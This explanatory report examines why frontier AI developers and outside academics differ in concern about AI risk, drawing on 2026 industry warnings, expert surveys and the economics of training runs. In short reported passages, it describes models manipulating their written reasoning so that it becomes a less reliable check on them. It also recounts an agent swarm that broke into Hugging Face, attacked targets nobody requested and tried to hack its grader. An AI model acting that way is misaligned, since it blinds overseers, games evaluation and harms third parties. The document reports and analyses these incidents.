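# Why frontier AI developers and outside academics differ in their concern about societal risk

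## Who disagrees with whom, and about which risks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Academics (university researchers who do not work for a frontier developer) and civil-society critics (campaigners, journalists and non-profit researchers) scrutinise them from outside. Hardly any of these outsiders could afford to train such a model. Insiders and outsiders have argued for years about how much harm AI might do to society and, unusually for an industry, some of the gravest warnings come from the people who build the product.

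### The warnings of September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay the company published on 6 September, that internal results led him to expect the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He doubted that alignment, the effort to make an AI try to do the right thing by human standards, would keep up. OpenAI checks alignment mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

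Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science and was staying at the company, publicly took Coxon's side. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

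Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. One was the start of recursive self-improvement, which he dated to roughly that summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits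 to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Some outsiders see the AI industry's warnings of catastrophe as a sales pitch. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a technology able to end civilisation sounds worth the enormous sums investors are putting into it. Richard Seymour made a similar case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), as did the technology critic Paris Marx in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026).

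### Divisions within each camp

The people in these exchanges do not divide into company staff who are frightened and academics who are not.

Some company leaders openly resisted the September calls for restraint. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies the frontier developers, told a San Francisco audience to run "as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that other executives bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Safety staff tend to speak more bluntly than their employers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction in video testimony, which Reuters described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies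 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior people generally worried more, though this is one insider's impression and not a count.

Investors are a third party inside the industry, and the companies tell them about both the dangers of AI and its commercial promise. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective shareholders, ahead of its stock-market listing, that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also advertising a $30 trillion market.

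The outsiders disagree just as sharply. In AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, said that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and asked for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the focus on extinction absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but insisted that AI already does harm. Campaigners disagree too. In a pair of essays commissioned by the news site Zeteo that September, Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author, argued that the extinction threat is real, and Marx replied that the companies themselves are the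 greater threat, chiefly to the environment.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, is the best-known sceptic, and his career has been largely in industry. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that extinction did not worry him at all.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites cases like Hinton's and Bengio's as part of an argument that experts without company ties are as concerned as those with them. The cases rule out the theory that experts are alarmed only because companies pay them, but they don't establish the general claim. These are famous individuals, and Hinton was at Google until the year he spoke out, so whether he counts as an insider depends on the date. Surveys are needed to determine where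 the typical member of each group stands.

### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and people who argue about its size often have different ones in mind.

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work. They drove most of the public anger about AI in the United States until September 2026. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists jobs, faked videos, electricity bills and data centres as the main causes of that anger.

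Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. Fraud with a cloned voice is both misuse and a present harm, but the companies' warnings focus on larger cases. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Pachocki writes about models that can break into all but the most secure computer systems, and about engineered pathogens.

Concentration of power is the danger that AI lets a small group dominate everyone else. Both camps raise this risk but blame different groups for it. Pachocki worries that a few people with a large computer may one day be able to do what once took thousands of experts. Marcus thinks power is already concentrating to the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that talk of extinction has helped them by attracting investment.

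Hubinger and Bengio chiefly fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their operators did not choose and people can no longer stop them. Seymour rejects the reasoning behind this fear. In his view, a language model has no goals of its own, only regular outputs that researchers find convenient to describe as goals, so researchers who say a model is scheming to survive mistake a description for a cause. Loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse both fall under catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

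Pachocki expects the categories of misuse and loss of control to blur together, since an agent trained to commit crimes may go well beyond what its operator intended. People can also classify the same event differently. Amodei sees the Hugging Face break-in as a small rehearsal for loss of control. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside "sandboxes" (sealed test environments) that OpenAI had designed badly. The two men barely differ over what happened, but if LeCun is right, better engineering and management would have prevented the break-in, and it is poor evidence for slowing the whole field.

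### What "concern" consists of

Two people can be concerned about the same risk in different ways. Concern has at least five parts: how likely someone thinks the harm is, how severe it would be, what priority it deserves, what remedy they favour, and how far they trust the companies.

A probability estimate means little without an event, a deadline and a condition. Hubinger's estimate covers the death of all humans within ten years, while Hinton's has no deadline. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, once gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, which leaves open when or whether it will. Averaging such numbers makes little sense. Views that seem to conflict may also be compatible. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at somewhat over 10 percent in a decade also thinks it probably won't. The real disagreement is about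 whether AI would try to take over and how it could kill everyone. Marcus sees no sign that machines are trying to take over, now or soon, and says he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would go on to kill every human. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating disaster as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what developers and governments do. On that view, a high estimate may partly be a judgement about how people are likely to act.

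Severity can outweigh a low probability. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is ten times too high could still rank the danger above nearly everything else. Someone could also expect serious accidents, such as the internet takeover Amodei describes, but think extinction very unlikely.

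Many critics disagree with those who warn of extinction about which risks should take priority. Seymour objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing. This objection assumes that attention and political effort are limited, and someone could accept it while granting that the long-term danger is real. But worry about one danger need not reduce worry about another, and whether it does is a factual question.

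People who share a concern about AI can recommend opposite remedies. Pachocki wants slowdowns, but he also thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urges employees to quit. Amodei still gives the same warning but has changed his mind about the remedy. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he now thinks slowing down is necessary. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause for reasons that have little to do with how safe AI is. He told reporters that China would not stop and that falling behind would matter more than anything else.

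Karpf disagrees with Amodei about how far to trust AI companies, although he believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees that a commercial race makes things worse. In his response to Amodei, he objects that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that outside evaluators will not stay independent unless government compels the companies to admit them. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors work inside banks because the law puts them there. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, is at least as alarmed as Amodei and trusts the companies no more than Karpf does. He told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing amounts to not speeding up a lot, and that they exaggerate how much they must wait for one another.

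### How the models are made

Part of the dispute depends on a few technical facts. Compute is the processing power a developer uses to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. A training run is the single large computation that produces a model. During the run, a program makes an enormous number of small corrections to the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds.

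A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Its simplest version, for compute alone, is

L = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the model's error, for instance in predicting the next word of a text, and C is the compute. E is the error that remains however much compute is used, and researchers estimate A and b from smaller runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89 percent, of the error above E. Cutting that error by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase. Improvement is therefore fairly predictable but increasingly expensive, which is why frontier models come from developers who can raise the money. Pachocki says that OpenAI learned this around 2017 and sought far more compute than it had planned to use.

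The formula predicts average error, but not which abilities will come with a lower error or how the model will behave when it has them. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A good deal of the fear inside the companies comes from this combination of steady gains in power and uncertain behavior.

Outsiders can examine some models much more closely than others. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and study. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own machines, and most academics can only send the model questions and read its replies.

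### Possible causes, and what a cause can prove

Several things could make insiders and outsiders disagree. A company that has paid for a huge training run must earn the money back, which gives it a reason to keep going and play down danger. Warnings might also help the company by impressing investors or by encouraging regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Academics and critics have money and reputations at stake too. People who already fear AI may seek jobs at the companies that talk about it most, which would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them. If working there changes what people believe, the result is an affiliation effect, a difference in judgement that goes with the employer. Researchers who lack compute may study problems that need little of it and come to regard those as the important ones.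 VandeHei and Allen note that company staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so staff may simply know more.

The origin of someone's view of the risk cannot show that the view is false, and rejecting it on that basis is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a roofer warns a homeowner that the roof will leak before winter. The roofer may be giving the warning only to get the work, but whether the roof leaks depends on the tiles. A homeowner who cannot get up to look may reasonably give the warning less weight and ask somebody who is not bidding for the job, but will still not know the state of the roof.

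Serazio allows that the danger can be real and the warning can be advertising as well. Self-interest can also make researchers worry too little, if Bengio is right about himself. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' arguments about safety because he needed to believe that the work he loved could do no harm.

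## How far developers and academics differ in surveys

University and company researchers disagree less in surveys than the public debate suggests. Both groups give about the same odds that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power. They differ most over whether AI companies deserve trust. But most surveys group frontier developers' staff with everyone else who works on AI for a business, so the "industry" figures are weak evidence about the views of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

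### The odds of extinction

The best-known comparison comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI research venues in 2022. They offered $50 for a response, and 2,778 people replied, 15 percent of those contacted.

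Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most general asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16 percent. When Grace and colleagues split the extinction answers by employer, the median was 5 percent in both academia and industry.

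Another question produced nearly the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome and 15 percent to one that was bad on balance. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of 30 percent to an outcome that was good on balance, compared with 25 percent among academics.

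The two groups may think differently even though their medians match. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent even if the higher answers in one group rise. Comparing medians did show differences between other groups, however. The median was 10 percent among people who took their first degree in Asia. It was 9 percent among those who had thought a lot about the subject, perhaps because worry had led them to think about it.

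These answers also date from 2023, long before the models and incidents that Pachocki and Amodei cite in their warnings. AI Impacts questioned researchers again in 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a much sharper division, which separated AI safety researchers from both academics and industry researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, academics averaged 3.27, industry researchers 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. On the statement that people can always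 turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 2.93, 2.71 and 1.29, in the same order.

Only 16 percent of Field's respondents, at most 18 people, worked in industry, so the difference of 0.3 between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. The gap to the safety researchers is too large to be due to chance, but there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. In this small sample, respondents' specialism predicted their concern far better than their employer did.

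Field also tested how well people knew the ideas behind the warnings. Seventy percent of the academics had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but low concern could instead be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

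### Trust and optimism

The clearest difference by employer appears in a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Pew drew its list of experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and 12 percent of those listed took part. About 670 respondents worked at a college or university and about 210 at a private company.

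McClain and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty percent of the university experts had little or none, compared with 39 percent of the company experts, a gap of 21 points. The gap was only 8 points when they were asked about government, with 56 percent of university experts and 48 percent of company experts having little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. In groups of this size, an 8-point gap is near the limit of what chance could produce, but a 21-point gap is far beyond it. Part of the 21-point gap may exist because the question asked company staff to judge their own industry.

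Company experts were also more optimistic. Sixty-three percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 55 percent of university experts. Fifty-four percent of company experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 45 percent of university experts. The shares who were more concerned than excited were much closer, at 12 and 15 percent. This resembles the AI Impacts result, in which industry researchers expected more good without expecting less catastrophe. However, 10 percent of Pew's company experts expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 17 percent of university experts.

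Optimism differed more by gender than by employer. Among all the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The figures by employer are not adjusted for gender or age, so some of the gap between universities and companies could reflect differences in the gender or age of the respondents.

The table sets these results against the parts of concern that the previous section separated.

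| Part of concern | Measure | University or academia | Company or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Median chance of extinction or similar loss of power (Grace and colleagues) | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood and severity together | Expect a negative effect on the US over 20 years (McClain and colleagues) | 17% | 10% |
| Priority | Average agreement, from 1 to 5, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 3.95 | 3.71 |
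| Remedy | Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (McClain and colleagues) | 61% | 50% |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly (McClain and colleagues) | 60% | 39% |

None of these surveys measures how severe respondents think a risk is separately from how likely they think it is. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality. As Grace and colleagues point out, someone might give such an answer because the scenario seems disastrous or because it seems likely. The answers do show that worry about present harms is very common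 among the same researchers who give extinction a 5 percent chance. Seymour fears that talk of extinction crowds out such worries, but it had not eliminated them in this group by 2023.

There is little evidence on remedies, because people who want more control over AI in their own lives may not want to halt a training run. Researchers as a whole disagree about pace. In the AI Impacts survey, 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38 percent preferred faster progress, and the rest were content with the current speed. Still, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and found little consensus within or between the professional groups.

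### Frontier staff inside the "industry" figures

All three surveys group frontier AI developers with the rest of industry, a weakness that matters more here than it did for their original purposes. Pew's category is "private company or business", which would include a bank, a hospital software firm or a two-person start-up. Its list of conferences included a summit on AI in finance and another on language software in healthcare. AI Impacts and Field used similarly broad categories. Since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, most of the industry respondents almost certainly worked elsewhere.

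A small group of frontier staff could hold extreme views without moving the industry median much. If 10 of every 100 industry respondents worked for a frontier developer, and all 10 put the chance of extinction at 50 percent, the median would still be the answer of someone only slightly more worried than the typical person among the other 90. The matching medians of 5 percent are therefore good evidence that working for a company is not, in general, associated with more or less fear of extinction, but they cannot rule out an affiliation effect at Anthropic or OpenAI.

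In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) separated developers from academics, although they used interviews rather than a survey. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, the route to recursive self-improvement. Seven of the 25 worked for a frontier developer at the time, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics.

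In this study, the frontier staff were more worried than the academics. Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and those who showed little concern about it were mostly academics. Most frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field.

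Both groups had exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a researcher at a frontier developer expected change to be gradual rather than explosive.

The interviews suggest the direction of a possible gap between developers and academics, but they cannot measure its size. The study recruited ten participants through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. Many of the others had published or presented work on self-improving AI, so the academics in the study had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. That could make the gap look smaller than it is. A single researcher identified the themes, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts by each participant's position.

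### Expected speed and expected risk

People who otherwise think alike can disagree about how dangerous AI is because they disagree about how fast it will advance. The best evidence for this comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asks a group that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists for numerical forecasts about AI every month, and compares them with the views of the general public.

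In the panel's ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

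The institute reports a single median for all its experts in this wave, so the forecasts do not show whether company staff and academics differ. But if frontier staff expect something like the rapid scenario and academics something like the slow one, these forecasts imply that the two groups would give very different estimates of the risk, even if they agree completely about what each scenario would bring.

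Company leaders seem to expect faster progress than most experts. The blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's earlier results, noted that leaders of frontier companies had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expected it later. This compares a few executives' public statements with experts' survey forecasts, and executives have an incentive to impress investors. The comparison is also weaker evidence about company researchers than about executives.

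*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, said the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. One reader checked the underlying report and argued that this summary misstated the experts' answers.

The ninth wave also included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 70 percent, and the general public gave 35 percent. Forecasters agree far more widely that AI will cause a serious accident than that it will kill a tenth of humanity. Some participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

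### Non-response and wording

Most people ignore invitations to surveys like these, and those who reply may be unusual. A reader commenting on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the AI Impacts results, suspected that researchers with little interest in AI risk had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. In principle, the effect could be large, since the true median would be zero if all of the 85 percent who did not reply would have answered zero.

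AI Impacts replied that such a large bias is very unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few quit when the subject came up. People who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent, so the headline figure cannot be due to people who were already alarmed about the subject.

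This last point is persuasive against the charge that campaigners dominated the survey, but less effective against the possibility that people who had considered the danger and dismissed it chose not to respond. AI Impacts accepts that this happens. A small informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who did not reply, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high.

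A bias affects the comparison between employers only if it differs between the two groups. If worried academics answered eagerly while worried company staff kept quiet, the medians could be equal despite a real gap in concern. The reply does not address this possibility.

Critics have also asked whether funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, shaped the survey's results. AI Impacts replied that it had little reason to please any one donor because funding for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

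Wording is the more serious problem with taking the percentages literally. One of the three extinction questions covered only extinction or loss of power caused by a failure to control advanced AI. That cannot be more probable than extinction or loss of power caused by AI advances of any kind, yet its median estimate was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. This small change in phrasing shifted the median by more than the difference between academia and industry.

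Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others answered a similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this 69-year gap as a sign that framing strongly affects expert surveys. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events.

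These effects distort comparisons less when both groups answered the same question. If a phrase pushes everyone's answer up, the answers of academics and company staff should both rise, and the difference between them may remain. Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable, such as comparing AI Impacts' 5 percent for extinction or loss of power with the panel's 10 percent for mass death after rapid progress.

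### Samples chosen for their concern

Much higher estimates also circulate, often from people who gathered because they were worried. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. The median was 25 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The lowest answer was the same as the typical AI researcher's in 2023.

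*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, taken before the event began, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with AI Impacts' 5 percent. The paper lists several likely reasons for the difference, including the audience's decision to attend, a change in the wording and two more years of progress in AI.

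Comparing a frontier developer's safety team with ordinary computer science professors risks the same mistake, because it mixes the effect of the employer with the effect of the specialism. Field's small survey suggests that the specialism matters more. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate covers a narrower event and a shorter period than the survey questions did, so it is more alarming than a 10 percent answer to any of them. But double-digit estimates are not limited to company safety teams. Between 41 and 51 percent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, depending on which extinction question they received, put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

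## What frontier training costs and why it pushes companies to keep going

The companies whose leaders give the gravest warnings about AI also spend more on building it every year. These leaders could be sincere and still keep spending, because a frontier developer has to commit money years before it knows what its models will be able to do, and a company that stopped alone might lose its business without making anyone much safer.

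### The price of a training run

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, in which case only that fraction counts.

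The cost follows from the compute:

cost ≈ compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, is the one behind xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 83 trillion tokens would take that much compute. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14, a run of this size needs 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, which is about 347 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $700 million, and 100,000 chips would take nearly five months.

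Small changes in the assumptions change the estimated cost a lot. If utilisation falls to 30 percent, the run costs about $930 million. If utilisation stays at 40 percent but each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs just over $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run so far is estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of the chips over time instead of assuming an hourly rent, so its estimates support the worked example only roughly.

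### How fast the bill is growing

Training costs have multiplied each year, though the rate is uncertain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. That fits two of its other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the $700 million run would become an $8.6 billion run in two years.

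Poleg's chart implies slower growth, about a doubling each year, since it shows a tenfold rise in a little over three years. But companies publish very little about their recent runs, so the chart may be missing the largest ones.

The final run is also only part of a model's cost. Chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Cottier and colleagues. Developers also run many smaller experiments to choose a design and fit their scaling laws, and they abandon some large runs that go wrong. The formula doesn't include any of these costs. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025. The training budget would have paid for almost six runs like the one above.

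In the three months to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

### Expensive to make, cheap to copy and soon out of date

A developer pays for training once and can then copy the model for almost nothing. Answering customers' questions costs much less than customers pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so serving customers took about 15% of it.

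Most of the compute went to work other than serving models, such as experiments and the training of later models. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Even if the half-year's entire serving cost had fallen in that quarter, it would have made up less than half of that spending.

Data centres have a similar cost structure. One that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, by Epoch AI's estimate. Switching it off therefore saves the owner little compared with what it cost to build. Construction takes about two years, so developers must order capacity for models not yet designed.

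The models lose their value quickly. Epoch AI found that new techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A rival could match a $700 million model for about $230 million a year later, and for about $80 million a year after that. Epoch AI also expects training runs longer than about nine months to be a poor investment, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods could overtake them. Prices fall as well. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

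On their own, falling development costs give a company a reason to wait, since the same model will cost a third as much next year. But waiting becomes expensive if a rival goes ahead or the company has already ordered the computers.

### Raising money for models that do not exist yet

In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Much of it was arranged in early 2026, before revenue surged, so the lenders were betting on the earnings of future models.

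The prospectus that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing in November 2026 warns of catastrophe, but it also shows how far the company has committed itself to frontier development. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. In the first half of 2026, the operating loss shrank to $693 million. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge. Anthropic recorded the charge because it had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders can convert into shares, and those notes had risen in value. The charge is therefore little guide to whether selling AI is profitable.

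By mid-2026, Anthropic was close to covering its running costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of expensive compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

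Future bills create greater pressure. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The payments stretch to 2045, but $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would take in about $68 billion over a year, which would not cover those payments.

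Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. According to Kahn, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. The company wrote in the prospectus that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

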